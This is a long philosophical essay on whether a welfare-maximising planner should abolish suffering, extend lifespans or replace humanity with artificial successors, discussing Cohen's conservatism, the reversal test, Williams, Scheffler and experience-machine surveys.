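We can't infer from one fictional character how often real people would get bored. A discussion published by IEET, an institute concerned with the ethics of new technology, reports Samuel Scheffler's objection that Williams's argument applies equally to very long lives that end. It adds that nobody knows whether a real person of 342 would feel as Elina does. Some people are bored at forty, and others might stay curious for thousands of years.

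Even if Williams is completely right, his argument gives the planner a reason to let people stop living when they have had enough, as Elina does, but no reason to keep ageing or to let people die at eighty.

### Scarce time and new people

In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Scheffler argues that we need to die because valuing something involves giving it priority over other things, and we have to set priorities because our time is short. He adds that we understand our lives as a series of stages, and that loss, illness and danger shape what we mean by health, safety and success. He doubts that beings without any of this could value things as we do.

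Suppose a woman has sixty adult years and twenty possible projects that would each take ten years. She can complete only six, so if she chooses to study birds she may have to give up the violin. If she lived for ever, she could complete all twenty in two centuries, and studying birds first would only delay the violin. Her choices would then be weaker evidence of what she most cared about.

But some opportunities come only once, however long we live. A father who spends ten years at sea misses his daughter's childhood, even if they both live for ever. Immortals would still have to decide whom to be with today, so Scheffler's argument shows at most that they would value some things less urgently. Mortality Matters, a philosophy podcast, defends Fischer against several objections of this kind but argues that he goes too far in saying that mortals and immortals could have all the same goods.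 That seems fair, because a last chance means something to us that it could not mean to someone with infinitely many more.

In *L'Chaim and Its Limits* (2001), Leon Kass, an American physician and bioethicist, says he thinks mortality makes us more engaged with life, more serious, more responsive to beauty and more capable of noble acts. He asks whether professional tennis players would enjoy playing a quarter more games. Many probably would, since players often dread retirement. If a quarter more life made people less serious, people who can expect eighty healthy years would be less serious than people who can expect sixty-four, and there is little sign of that.

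In *The Burden and Blessing of Mortality* (1992), the philosopher Hans Jonas distinguishes between the fact that we can die at any time and the fact that we must die eventually. Every living thing has to keep taking in matter from outside to go on existing, and it may fail. Jonas thinks this constant risk gives a living thing a stake in its own existence, which a stone does not have. He also thinks it is a blessing that old people die, because they make room for children, who see the world for the first time and ask questions that adults no longer ask.

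A person who never aged but could still drown would have the kind of stake Jonas describes, so his point about risk is no reason to keep ageing. His point about children is stronger, because if nobody died, people would eventually have to stop having children or find somewhere else to live. But a society where people lived five hundred years would still have some children, and Jonas gives no reason to think our present lifespan is the best compromise.

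### Gifts, fear and repugnance

Michael Sandel worries about the attitude of people who would remove human limits. In *The Case against Perfection* (2007), he argues that parents who design their children lose the ability to accept them as gifts. Parenthood, he says, teaches what William May calls "openness to the unbidden". He expects the wish for mastery to weaken humility and solidarity, because people who know their talents are partly luck have more reason to share with those who were less lucky. If we chose our own talents, the successful might think they deserved everything they had, and we might blame disabled people for their disabilities.

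Sandel accepts medicine that restores health, so his argument has little force against preventing chronic pain or depression. Smallpox was as unbidden as musical talent, and nobody thinks we should have been open to it. He has a better case against parents who choose every detail of a child's personality. But a child born with a high set-point for mood could still surprise her parents in many ways. If inequality is the main worry, giving every child the same protection from misery might reduce it.

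Jonas and Kass sometimes use our feelings to judge which limits matter. Goldin (2026), in *Human Nature and the Transhuman*, describes Jonas's "heuristics of fear", in which we imagine people altering themselves and treat our revulsion as a sign that they have lost something valuable. In Goldin's example, we fear a brain connected to other brains by wi-fi but not an artificial heart. Kass similarly treats widespread repugnance at human cloning as evidence against it.

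Nussbaum objects that disgust is a poor guide to morality, and Goldin notes that many people once felt disgust at interracial families. Goldin is more lenient towards Jonas, because nobody can be prejudiced against a group that does not exist yet, but he still sees no reason to trust our intuitions about the distant future. Dread may make us notice a good we had overlooked, but we still have to identify that good and ask whether it depends on the limit.

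### Nietzsche and Brady on suffering

Most of these arguments defend limits and accept the suffering that comes with them, but Nietzsche valued suffering more directly. In *Beyond Good and Evil* (1886), he mocks people who want to abolish it and says that the discipline of great suffering has produced every enhancement of humanity so far.

In *The Affirmation of Life* (2006), Bernard Reginster interprets Nietzsche's will to power as a desire to overcome resistance. Anyone who wants to overcome resistance must also want there to be some, just as a chess player who wants a hard-won victory must want a good opponent. Since resistance frustrates us while it lasts, people who value overcoming it cannot consistently wish for a life without frustration.

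This is a constitutive argument, but resistance need not be agonising. A mathematician stuck on a proof for a month meets plenty of resistance. On Pearce's proposed scale, she might fall to 75 while stuck and rise to 95 when she succeeded. A follower of Nietzsche could object that she hasn't really struggled if she felt wonderful throughout, but he would then be valuing the pain as well as the difficulty, and he would need another argument for that. Nietzsche also cared most about exceptional people, while a welfare measure has to count everyone whom the same suffering crushes.

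Michael Brady defends the value of suffering for ordinary people in *Suffering and Virtue* (2018). He defines suffering as an unpleasant experience that the person wants to stop. He thinks some suffering is a good response to something bad, as when a decent person feels remorse. He also argues that we need suffering to develop fortitude, patience, compassion and wisdom, and that people can show their commitment to one another by enduring hardship together.

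Remorse is probably Brady's best example, since it can be fitting in the same way as grief. Fortitude is a less clear example, because a climber who doesn't mind her aching legs may still be tough, yet by Brady's own definition she is not suffering. As for compassion, people can learn a good deal about pain from novels or from nursing others, even if less vividly.

None of this justifies the worst suffering. Dementia destroys the memory and judgement that someone would need to learn from it, and torturers usually aim to break a person's character. A baby who dies in pain does not live long enough to gain wisdom from it. A defender of suffering can admit all this and still want to keep remorse, disappointment and tiredness, but would then agree with an abolitionist about most of the suffering that now exists.

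People may also praise suffering because they have to live with it. Someone with an incurable illness has good reason to look for something valuable in it, and whole societies have looked for value in pain and early death. People who say that an illness made them better seldom want their children to have it. Their belief may be both comforting and true, but we should look for other evidence.

### Growth after adversity

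Psychologists usually measure growth after adversity by asking people about it. Tedeschi and Calhoun's *Posttraumatic Growth Inventory* (1996) has 21 statements on topics such as closeness to others and personal strength, and people rate how much they have changed in each respect because of a crisis. Wu and colleagues (2019) combined 26 studies of about 10,000 people who had experienced various traumas, and estimated that about half reported moderate or high growth. But to answer accurately, people have to remember what they were like before the crisis, compare that with how they are now, and work out what caused the difference.

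Frazier and colleagues tested these reports in *Does Self-Reported Posttraumatic Growth Reflect Genuine Positive Change?* (2009). They measured things such as gratitude, life satisfaction and relationships in a large group of American students, then did so again about two months later. In between, 122 of the students went through a traumatic event. How much these students said they had grown was mostly unrelated to how much their scores had changed. Those who reported more growth tended to have become more distressed, while those whose scores improved tended to have become less distressed. Because two months is a short time to become wiser, the study is stronger evidence against the questionnaire than against growth itself.

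Mangelsdorf, Eid and Luhmann looked at longer periods in *Does Growth Require Suffering?* (2019), which combined 122 longitudinal studies of more than 98,000 people. They found some improvement in self-esteem, relationships and sense of mastery after both good and bad events, and no general evidence that bad events had the stronger effect. They found no real growth in meaning or spirituality. In most of the studies with a comparison group, people who had been through the event did not change significantly more than people who had not, so some of the apparent growth may have happened anyway as people got older.

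The best evidence for a benefit concerns moderate adversity. In *Whatever Does Not Kill Us* (2010), Seery, Holman and Silver followed 2,398 Americans over several years and asked which of 37 kinds of adverse event they had experienced. People who had been through a few of these events were less distressed and more satisfied with their lives than people who reported many or none. But the study was observational, and people who report no adversity are unusual. They may differ in other ways or may have forgotten what happened to them.

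These studies offer some evidence that a little hardship toughens people, but hardly any that severe suffering usually improves them. They also leave out people who died from what happened to them, and probably miss many who were too ill to take part.

### How much human biology the goods need

Courage requires something to lose, achievement requires difficulty, and love, if Harris is right, requires people who could be heartbroken. None of these requires ageing or decades of pain. Pearce's improved humans could have most of these goods if they could still fail and be injured, and Shiller thinks designers could give artificial beings limits too.

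Limits can also be mild, and we can choose many of them, as marathon runners do. But a limit that we can switch off at any time may be worth less than one we can't escape. A frightened climber who could call a rescue drone but doesn't is still brave, though less brave than a climber who has no drone. Being able to escape the limit matters more in love. A man who could turn off his grief when his wife died, and planned to, would hardly have made himself vulnerable by loving her. A planner who wanted to preserve such goods would have to leave some limits that people could not remove.

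A few goods seem to need bodies like ours. Haldane argues that the physical bond between a pregnant woman and her baby is part of a moral relationship that helps to make her who she is. Athletic achievement depends on what human muscles can do. Losing these goods would matter, but the many people who never become pregnant or take up a sport can still have excellent lives.

Nussbaum's reading of Aristotle suggests another reason to care about our own nature. According to *Friendship and Tragedy*, she thinks that wishing someone well means wishing for a life in which that sort of person still exists. If I am social by nature, a perfectly happy hermit would not be me, so I cannot wish for his life as a good for myself. Goldin also discusses Nicholas Agar, who similarly opposes enhancements so radical that we would no longer value our experiences and activities as we do now, but objects that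 growing up and religious conversion can change people's values just as much.

That objection is a good argument against banning all such changes, but I may still reasonably refuse a future in which almost nothing I care about survives. My refusal would not settle whether a planner should create new beings with fewer limits, since they would have their own nature from the start and would not be giving up mine.

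## The case for keeping what already has value

Someone could accept that artificial successors would have better lives than ours, including all the limits that courage and love require, and still refuse to let them replace us. On this view, humanity is worth keeping because it already exists and has value, much as we keep an old friend after meeting someone wittier.

### Cohen's conservatism

G. A. Cohen, a Marxist philosopher at Oxford, defended this attitude shortly before his death. In *Rescuing conservatism*, Cohen (2011) describes a bias towards keeping what has value even when we could replace it with something more valuable. He thinks we can value a thing for more than the amount of value in it in two ways. We can value a fine painting as that particular painting, not just for how much beauty it has. We can also value something because of our own connection with it, as a woman may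 keep a wedding dress that nobody else would want.

Cohen's own example was All Souls College, Oxford. He thought nobody should turn it into a better research institution if that meant destroying its identity. *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement* (Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu, 2013) illustrates his view with a simpler case. Suppose Michelangelo had carved his David from a unique material, and could later destroy the statue and use the material to carve an Eve. Cohen would keep the David even if everyone agreed that the Eve would be more beautiful.

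Suppose Michelangelo's David is worth 100 and a statue of Eve that could replace it would be worth 105. A maximiser prefers Eve whichever statue exists. A conservative prefers David while David exists, but if Michelangelo had already replaced David with Eve, she would want to keep Eve, even if the alternative were a third statue worth 110. Her ranking depends on which statue already exists, so she can't be maximising a score that is the same from every starting point.

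Cohen did not think we should keep valuable things whatever the alternative. Harry (2007), in *The Truth in Conservatism*, quotes an earlier version of the essay in which Cohen declines to say how much weight the reason to keep them has against other reasons. That makes his view hard to apply to the planner. In the earlier example, the planet could support humans with a total score of 30 or artificial beings with a total of 150. A conservative would keep the humans only if the fact that they already exist were worth more than the extra 120, and Cohen gives her no way to tell whether it is. His objection to replacement is clear in Knutsson's Suboptimal Earth, where the gain may be slight, but much less clear when the new beings would fare a million times better.

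Shiller's gradual plan raises another difficulty for the conservative, because it destroys nobody. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu point out that only particular humans exist now, and that future humans do not yet exist to be conserved. The conservative has to say that humanity itself is an existing thing with value. She might compare it to All Souls, a college that has outlived many generations of fellows. Closing the college would destroy something even if every present fellow kept his rooms for life. A species is less of an institution than a college, but languages, religions and ways of life also outlast individual people, and they could end with humanity too.

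Some philosophers try to explain Cohen's examples without giving up maximising. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, suggests that a thing's historical significance can be part of its value, in which case David may be worth more than a more beautiful replacement. But a planner who counted history would no longer be measuring only welfare. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, bases the bias on our attachments to things in our lives, which are painful to break. A welfare measure can include that pain, but nobody would feel it once the last attached people had died. The argument therefore seems to support replacing humanity slowly and gently more than keeping it.

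### Williams on loyalty to humanity

Shiller thinks attachment to our own species resembles bias towards our own race. Bernard Williams answered this kind of charge in "The Human Prejudice", a posthumous essay from 2006. He agreed that humans have no special importance to the universe, but he thought nothing else does either, because there is no cosmic point of view from which anything matters more or less. People who care specially about humans do so from a human point of view, and need not claim that humans matter more to the universe.

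Williams also thought the comparison with racism fails. Racists asked to justify themselves usually give a further reason, such as a belief about intelligence, that we can show is false. But "he's a human being" can fully explain why someone helped a stranger.

Bernard Williams was suspicious of perfectly impartial observers. He suggested that if we could feel all the suffering on Earth as vividly as our own, we might annihilate the planet. He also imagined well-informed, fair-minded aliens who take over the Earth and conclude that it would be better without us. If a human being agreed with them, Williams thought the only question left would be which side that person was on.

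This is a good reason to resist the aliens, but a weaker reason to oppose a peaceful handover. A loyal human could defend everyone now alive and not mind what kind of beings are born in three hundred years. If artificial children grew up in human families and spoke human languages, it would also be unclear which side they were on.

Williams worried that people who want to enhance humanity are disloyal to it, or even hate it. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu reply that replacing something is different from improving it. A man who leaves his wife for someone more charming treats her as replaceable, but a woman who helps her pathologically envious husband become less envious so that their marriage can survive does not treat him that way. If this distinction is right, loyalty is a stronger objection to replacing humans with successors, as Shiller proposes, than to making humans happier, as Pearce proposes.

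The same three philosophers later compared loyalty to humanity with the partiality most people allow towards family, friends and country. In *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement* (2016), they say that Williams and Cohen did not fully develop this idea. In *Bioconservatism, partiality, and the human nature objection to enhancement*, they argue that opponents of enhancement need the idea because Cohen's conservatism is not enough by itself.

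### The people who come after us

Samuel Scheffler argues that we need to die, and in the same book he argues that we also need other people to live after us. He asks us to imagine knowing that we will live to a normal age but that a disaster will destroy all human life thirty days after our death. In a second case, everyone becomes infertile, so nobody dies early but there is no next generation.

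Scheffler expects that most of us would be devastated in either case, and that many of our projects would seem pointless. Someone looking for a cure for cancer might see little reason to continue if nobody would be left to use it. He concludes that much of what we value depends on a "collective afterlife", by which he means other people living on Earth after we die. If so, the last generations in Benatar's or Shiller's plan could lose much of what makes their lives worth living, even if they remained healthy and had plenty of company.

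Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, replies that the people who come after us need not be human. His argument has three main steps:

1. The collective afterlife is an important source of meaning in our own lives.
2. We have reason to pursue projects that make such sources of meaning more secure.
3. Artificial offspring are more likely than biological ones to provide a collective afterlife, because they could be less prone to disease and infirmity.

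He concludes that we have reason to create them only if they would perceive the world much as we do, care about similar things and pursue similar plans. He bases this on the meaning they would give to our present lives, not on how good their own lives would be, and he allows that other duties might outweigh that reason.

Danaher's reply is persuasive about some projects. A composer might be delighted by an artificial audience that loved her music, though a cancer researcher would get little comfort from successors who could not develop cancer. The more the successors resembled us, the better they could continue what we care about. But maximising welfare might require giving them very different tastes and ambitions, so a planner might have to choose between sustaining the meaning of our lives and achieving the highest possible welfare. Danaher also argues only for creating artificial offspring,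 who could live alongside human children, so we could accept his whole argument and still keep humanity.

### The reversal test

People often prefer things as they are for no good reason. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes an experiment in which students received either a mug or a chocolate bar at random. About 90 per cent kept what they had when offered a swap, although roughly half should have preferred the other gift. In another study, two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with more reliable service than the other, chose between more reliable supplies and cheaper ones. Of the customers with the more reliable service, 60.2 per cent chose to keep it and 5.7 per cent chose the other group's service. Of those with the less reliable service, 58.3 per cent chose to keep it.

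Bostrom and Ord propose a test for this bias. If someone thinks that increasing a quantity would make things worse, we should ask her whether reducing it would also make things worse. If she says yes, she needs to explain why the present amount is better than a larger or smaller one. Without an explanation, we have reason to suspect bias.

The test's main example is intelligence, but it also applies to the capacity for pain. Let 100 stand for how much a given injury hurts now. Suppose a conservative opposes a safe treatment that would lower this to 80. She would presumably also oppose raising it to 120, so she has to explain why 100 is better than both.

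Natural selection favoured reproduction and not welfare, as Pearce argues, and our ancestors had no antibiotics or surgeons, so a defender of our current level of pain can't easily claim that evolution set it correctly. She could object that getting used to the change would be hard, but we would have to do it only once and would benefit for ever. She could also object that people might overlook serious injuries. Children who feel no pain show that a level of 0 is dangerous, but not that 80 is worse than 100.

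Bostrom and Ord's double reversal test is a stronger challenge to her view. Suppose a chemical gets into the water and makes every injury hurt 25 per cent more, raising the level of pain from 100 to 125. Doctors bring it back to 100 with a permanent treatment that reduces pain by a fifth. Years later the chemical disappears, and the level starts to fall towards 80. Hardly anyone would want to put the chemical back. But if it is good to let pain fall to 80 then, it is hard to see why it would be bad to use the treatment now.

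This is a strong argument for reducing pain somewhat, but a weaker one for eliminating it. As Bostrom and Ord say of large changes in general, it is less surprising if the best level lies somewhere within a wide range. The test doesn't apply directly to replacement, because being replaced is not a quantity we could increase or reduce.

### Whether the bias can be rational

The blog post *Against Conservatism About Value* objects that Cohen simply turned status quo bias into a theory. Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, agrees that conservatives have the bias but argues that it can be rational. Changing something valuable in either direction may damage it, so a conservative can explain why both an increase and a decrease seem bad without claiming that the present amount is ideal.

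One of Nebel's examples is the biblical story of Job. God lets Satan kill Job's children and destroy his wealth, then gives him ten more children and twice as many animals as before. Job still has good reason to wish he had kept his first family, and he would not be persuaded by any reversal test that this wish was only a bias.

Nebel also answers the worry that a conservative contradicts herself by preferring David to Eve in one situation and Eve to David in another. She would be inconsistent if she had both preferences at once, but she prefers each statue only when it is the one that exists.

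The story of Job shows that some attachment to what already exists is rational, but it concerns children whom their father loved. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu doubt that existence alone matters so much. They imagine that Michelangelo carves Eve without harming David, then immediately thinks of a better statue that would require destroying Eve. Most of us would mind losing Eve much less than losing David, probably because people have admired David for centuries. If history is what matters, conservatives have a better case for keeping humanity, which has a long history, than for keeping a newly acquired mug.

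Nebel's defence gives little support to someone who wants pain to stay at 100. She would have to name something valuable that the treatment would damage, and people don't value the exact intensity of a pain such as a toothache.

### How much change a conservative can accept

Cohen was uneasy about changing human nature. He described a man who gradually replaces defective pieces of his own flesh, including parts of his brain, with perfect artificial ones, and called the scenario "ghastly". He also said he would not want genetic engineers to remove all our bad features. He suggested that traits such as envy are part of what makes us the particular creatures we cherish.

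Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu argue that Cohen's view rules out much less than this suggests, because some enhancements conserve what already exists. A drug that stopped a man from ageing would preserve his memory, hearing and strength, much as masons preserve an old building by replacing worn stone. They add that Cohen's view seems to favour extending existing lives over creating new generations. On this point a conservative would disagree with Jonas, who welcomed death because it makes room for children.

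Some changes improve a thing without preserving it exactly as it was. All Souls College remained All Souls after it acquired plumbing and electricity, but a glass tower in the middle of the main quad would spoil it. That would be true even if the tower were built slowly, so the speed of a change isn't all that matters. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu call the acceptable changes "organic", meaning roughly that they don't break our sense of a shared history with the thing, and admit that this is hard to define. They think a conservative could reasonably oppose a plan to make every newborn child female, even if it led to a better outcome. Ending most chronic pain seems closer to adding plumbing than to building the tower, but ending all unpleasant feeling is harder to classify.

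One objection is that conservatives would have to defend bad arrangements merely because they exist. Cohen answered that justice always takes priority over the conservative bias, and Nebel says we have no such reason to preserve injustice or harm. These answers work well for slavery or torture, but less well when good and bad come together, as Cohen thought they do in human nature. If envy deserves protection because it is part of human nature, someone could argue that depression does too.

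But Cohen's own view of justice may count against protecting depression. He was an egalitarian who wanted to stop brute luck from determining how well off people are. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu infer that he should support genetic enhancement for people born with fewer talents. By the same reasoning, he should want to help people born with a low set-point for mood, which is nearly all an abolitionist could ask for as a first step.

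### What people think about extinction

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber tested how 2,507 people, drawn from the British and American public and from British students, judge human extinction. In the main experiments, people compared three outcomes similar to Parfit's: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Most thought extinction was the worst, but fewer than a quarter agreed with Parfit that the greater difference was between the two catastrophes.

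The answers depended heavily on the question. Nearly half of participants found extinction uniquely bad when the victims were zebras, or when the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them. About half did so when the experimenters told them to consider the long-term consequences, and about three quarters did when the experimenters added that survivors would create a wonderful future.

These results suggest that people who read about a catastrophe think mainly about its victims, so they pay little attention to what is lost afterwards. The answers about zebras fit Cohen's view fairly well, since people seem to care about losing a species as well as about the animals that die. The answers about a wonderful future fit it less well, because people cared more about survival when it led to something much better than what exists now.

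None of this can show whether extinction is bad. Opinions that change so much with the wording are weak evidence for any moral theory, although people's answers after considering the long-term consequences may deserve more weight than their first reactions. The comparison also left out the case Shiller asks about, in which happy successors live on after humanity. Someone who thinks it terrible for humanity to end with nobody left might judge that case differently.

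## What the measure counts as good for a person

Abolitionists, advocates of replacement and defenders of human limits all want lives to go well, but they disagree about what that involves. The disagreement matters even for a single life. Ruth, who is sixty, has arthritis in her hands and is grieving for a brother who died last year. She plays the violin in an amateur quartet and hopes it will one day record late Beethoven, although it probably isn't good enough. A planner could cure her arthritis, lift her mood, change what she wants, or connect her to a machine that gives her a lifetime of imaginary concerts.

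Which of these would do Ruth the most good depends on what counts as good for a person, the first of the five choices in a welfare measure. To isolate this choice, suppose that only Ruth's welfare matters and that her suffering and happiness have equal weight.

### Hedonism and the experience machine

A hedonist planner would consider only how Ruth's life feels. Arthritis and grief both hurt, so the planner would remove them, then look for whatever gave her the most pleasure for the longest time, whether that was new genes, a drug or a machine. For a hedonist, playing in a real quartet is better than imagining it only if it feels better, and the planner could make every imagined concert go perfectly.

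In *The Experience Machine*, Nozick (1974) used an imaginary machine to argue that hedonists are wrong. Someone floats in a tank while neuropsychologists stimulate her brain. She picks two years of experiences from a library, doesn't know during them that she is in the tank, and then comes out for a few minutes or hours to pick the next two years. Other people can plug in too, so nobody needs her to stay outside. In Nozick's 1989 version, friendly aliens provide the machines and people plug in for the rest of their lives. He asked whether this would be the best life, or tied for the best, as it should be if only experiences matter, not whether it would be better than a life of torture.

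Nozick expected most people to refuse. He said we want to do things, not just feel as if we had done them. We also want to be a certain sort of person, but there is no answer to whether someone who has spent years in a tank is brave or kind. And many of us want contact with a reality deeper than anything people can construct. He then imagined two more machines to supply what the first one lacks: a transformation machine that would give people whatever character they liked, and a result machine that would produce whatever effects they wanted in the world. These disturbed him too, because they would live our lives for us. Ruth might feel the same about a planner who made her a virtuoso overnight and released the recording in her name.

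He also gave a more ordinary example of a man who is proud of his art and happy with his family, and never finds out that the critics are pretending to admire him, his partner is unfaithful and his children detest him. Few parents would want such a life for their child, however pleasant it felt.

Some hedonists respond by changing what they count. Fred Feldman has suggested that enjoying something real could count for more than enjoying an illusion, which would let a hedonist prefer Ruth's actual quartet. But the planner would then have to consider more than how her life feels. John Stuart Mill ranked some kinds of pleasure above others, and Nozick asked whether enough of a lower pleasure could outweigh a higher one. If so, a maximiser who could easily produce lower pleasures with electrodes would soon give up on the higher ones. Otherwise, the planner would have to sacrifice any amount of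 comfort for even a small gain in higher pleasure, such as the enjoyment of one more line of poetry.

### What people choose

Most people refuse the machine, but this does not prove that reality is good for them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* treats Nozick's argument as an inference to the best explanation, namely that so many people care about reality because it is valuable. But reality is also where people already live, so their refusal might reflect only the status quo bias that Bostrom and Ord's reversal test is meant to detect.

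Felipe De Brigard tried to separate the two explanations in 2010 by asking American undergraduates to imagine that they were already in a machine and could leave. The Chronicle of Higher Education reported that 54 per cent chose reality when they were told nothing about their real lives, compared with 13 per cent when reality meant a maximum-security prison and 50 per cent when it meant life as a multimillionaire artist in Monaco. De Brigard concluded that people value the life they are used to, whether or not it is real.

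The Monaco answers are the most interesting, because leaving seems better for both pleasure and contact with reality, yet half of the students stayed. The prison answers show much less, because someone who values reality highly may still prefer a pleasant illusion to jail, and Nozick had set aside comparisons with dreadful lives. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions only the 13 per cent, which makes the evidence against him look stronger than it is. *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers 2018) reports that each group had only 24 students, so the true figure behind the 54 per cent could easily be anywhere from 35 to 72 per cent.

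Asking people whether they would leave the machine also reverses the status quo bias instead of removing it, since the machine becomes the status quo. In an earlier paper, *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2014) tried to design a question that favoured neither side. In his scenario, a stranger called Boris has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality without noticing the switches, and nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must now choose one or the other for good, and will forget having chosen. Of 82 students, 54.5 per cent said the machine would be best for Boris, whereas only 16 per cent of another 79 said they would plug into the machine in Nozick's original scenario.

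Status quo bias probably explains only part of this difference. Weijers attributes 16 percentage points to clearing up distractions in Nozick's wording, 12 to choosing for a stranger, and 12 to dividing the stranger's past equally. The distractions were real, since about a third of those who refused the original scenario gave reasons that ignored Nozick's instructions. The effect of choosing for a stranger is harder to interpret, because it may make people more objective, but we also tend to want comfort for others and something more ambitious for ourselves.

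Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, points out that Boris's life in the machine is far more enjoyable than his real one. People who choose the machine for him may think reality matters but so much pleasure matters more. Rowland therefore made the two lives equally happy and asked 81 people recruited online to choose between them. This time, 73 chose reality.

Rowland's survey did not let participants answer that the two lives were equally good, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a severe flaw. It may be less severe, because participants also explained their answers, and only one of the 73 said it made no difference. A bigger problem is that participants gave up nothing by choosing reality. Anyone who thought there was even a small chance that reality matters had a reason to pick it, so the result shows that most people give reality some weight,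 but not how much.

People may value reality partly because other people are in it. In 2018 Weijers asked 140 Americans to imagine being offered a life in a revised version of Nozick's experience machine, and 42 per cent said they should accept. He asked another 101 to imagine the same offer, but with all their family and friends already in machines of their own, and 68 per cent said they should accept. Nozick thought a tank in which everyone shared the same illusion would be less objectionable than a private one, but still objectionable.

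People are also more willing to accept artificial pleasure when it doesn't deceive them about their surroundings. Hindriks and Douven found in 2018 that 29 per cent of people would accept an experience machine, but 53 per cent would take a pill that gave them the pleasure without replacing their surroundings. Pearce's proposal is closer to the pill than to the machine, so hostility to the machine is poor evidence of hostility to abolishing suffering. People seem far less keen on pleasure alone. When Inglis asked participants at a Chinese university in 2021 about a world where every sentient being was plugged into a machine that gave constant pleasure and no virtual reality, only 5.3 per cent thought it a future we should want.

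In *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, Löhr (2018) found that philosophers answered these questions only slightly more consistently than other people and were about as likely to ignore the instructions.

Weijers concluded that his fairer question gives no strong evidence for or against the view that only experiences matter. *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) goes further, pointing to people who find meaning in virtual worlds such as Second Life. But these people meet others there, which Nozick's original machine does not allow. For hedonism to be right, reality must count for nothing, yet even in Boris's case nearly half of the students preferred reality to a much more enjoyable life. The experiments have weakened Nozick's argument against hedonism but give little support to hedonism itself.

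### Desires and how to change them

A desire theorist would start from what Ruth wants, which is to have working hands, play in a better quartet and, perhaps, go on missing her brother. She wants to play with her friends, not hallucinate them, so on this view the machine would make her life worse. Bramble (2016), in *The Experience Machine*, questions whether desire theorists can deal with the machine so easily. A minority of people do want to plug in, and a desire theorist has to say that they would be better off plugged in. Nozick avoided this by holding that contact with reality is good for us whether or not we desire it.

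Counting satisfied desires as welfare is harder to defend when a planner can change what people want. Suppose we add up the strengths of Ruth's satisfied desires and subtract the strengths of her frustrated ones. Her wish to record Beethoven has strength 10 and is frustrated, while her wish for a good breakfast has strength 2 and is satisfied every day, so her score is −8. If the planner removes the wish to record, her score rises to 2. If the planner then gives her five new wishes of strength 4 for things she already has, such as tap water and daylight, it rises to 22. Her score has gone up even though she has achieved nothing and has lost the ambition that motivated her.

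Parfit describes a similar case in *Reasons and Persons*, in which a drug gives no pleasure but makes people wake every morning with an intense desire for more, which they can immediately satisfy. If satisfying more strong desires is always better, the addict gains. If desires are like debts, as in Singer's comparison, the planner can't raise the score by adding such desires, but can still delete those that are hard to satisfy.

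Parfit suggested counting only desires about how one's life goes as a whole. Ruth would rather spend her life attempting something difficult than wanting water and getting it, so on this view the planner should not change her ambition. But the planner could change that preference too. A theorist might reply that only the desires Ruth has now should count. That would protect her from the planner, but the same rule would have let Ruth at sixteen, when she hated practising, decide what was good for her at sixty.

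People's desires also shrink without anyone interfering. Jon Elster compared this to the fox in the fable, who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Sen worried about people who have been poor or oppressed for so long that they no longer want what they have no hope of getting. They may have few frustrated desires, in which case their lives would count as good on a measure based on desires. Abolitionists could say something similar about most people's acceptance of ageing and death. Perhaps people want to live for about eighty years because nobody has offered them more. Still, adapting isn't always a mistake. If Ruth's arthritis turned out to be incurable and she took up conducting, she need not be deceiving herself about how much she enjoyed it.

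Other desire theorists count what Ruth would want if she knew all the relevant facts, including what each life would be like. This helps when a wish depends on ignorance. But nobody can live one life in the machine and another outside it, then compare them without either one affecting their judgment. As Gloor argued about Metzinger's machine, there are many ways to make someone's conflicting wishes consistent, so the answer may depend on which method the planner chooses.

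### Satisfaction with life

Ruth rates her satisfaction with her life as a whole at 6 out of 10, partly because she compares herself with a friend from music school who became a soloist. She might say 8 if she had better hands and a better quartet. She might also say 8 if the planner made her forget the friend or gave her a drug that lowered her standards, and she might say 10 in the machine. A simple life-satisfaction theory would count every rise to 8 as an equal improvement.

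The philosopher L. W. Sumner counts people's satisfaction only if they are well informed about their lives and have formed their standards for themselves. Ruth's 10 in the machine would then be no guide to her welfare, because she would be wrong about nearly everything in her life. Satisfaction from the drug would not count either. But if Ruth decided for herself that playing as an amateur was good enough, her rating would rise without any change in her circumstances, and she might be wiser.

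A planner using this theory would have only an indirect reason to remove pain. Ruth's arthritis matters if it makes her less satisfied with her life, as chronic pain usually does. Someone who is proud of what she has endured may be quite satisfied with a painful life and less satisfied with an easier one.

### Lists and human nature

If Ruth's good consists of knowledge, friendship, achievement and pleasure, curing her arthritis would help with at least two of them, while the machine would take away most of the first three. Abolition would deprive her of something only if the list includes goods that need some suffering or danger, as courage may.

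The result depends on how much each item on the list counts, as well as on which items are included. Suppose that Ruth's real life contains 20 points of pleasure and 40 of everything else on the list, while the machine offers 100 points of pleasure and nothing else. Life in the machine then scores higher, by 100 to 60, even though the theorist believes that friendship and achievement are good for her. Many of the people in Weijers's and Rowland's surveys may hold a view like this. Anyone who holds it and wants to stop a maximiser from plugging Ruth in has to limit how much pleasure can add to a life or hold that no amount of pleasure can make up for losing friendship.

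Perfectionists think that a good life consists in developing valuable capacities. Some tie these to human nature, as Thomas Hurka did in *Perfectionism* (1993) with the physical and rational capacities he considered essential to human beings. On this kind of view, Ruth does better by practising than by feeling content. Curing her arthritis is good mainly because it frees her hands, and turning her into some other kind of being would not perfect her as a human. Misery that left her capacities intact would not make her life any worse, which is hard to believe. A perfectionist can avoid this by also counting pleasure and the absence of pain as good.

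Levin (2024), in *Transhumanism Is Dangerously Unradical*, describes transhumanists who would raise selected capacities, above all intelligence and lifespan, so far beyond any recognisable human limit that people with them would be "posthuman". A planner with this aim would have no reason to keep Ruth's human limits for their own sake. If only intelligence and lifespan counted, the planner would have no direct reason to relieve her grief either.

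### Capabilities

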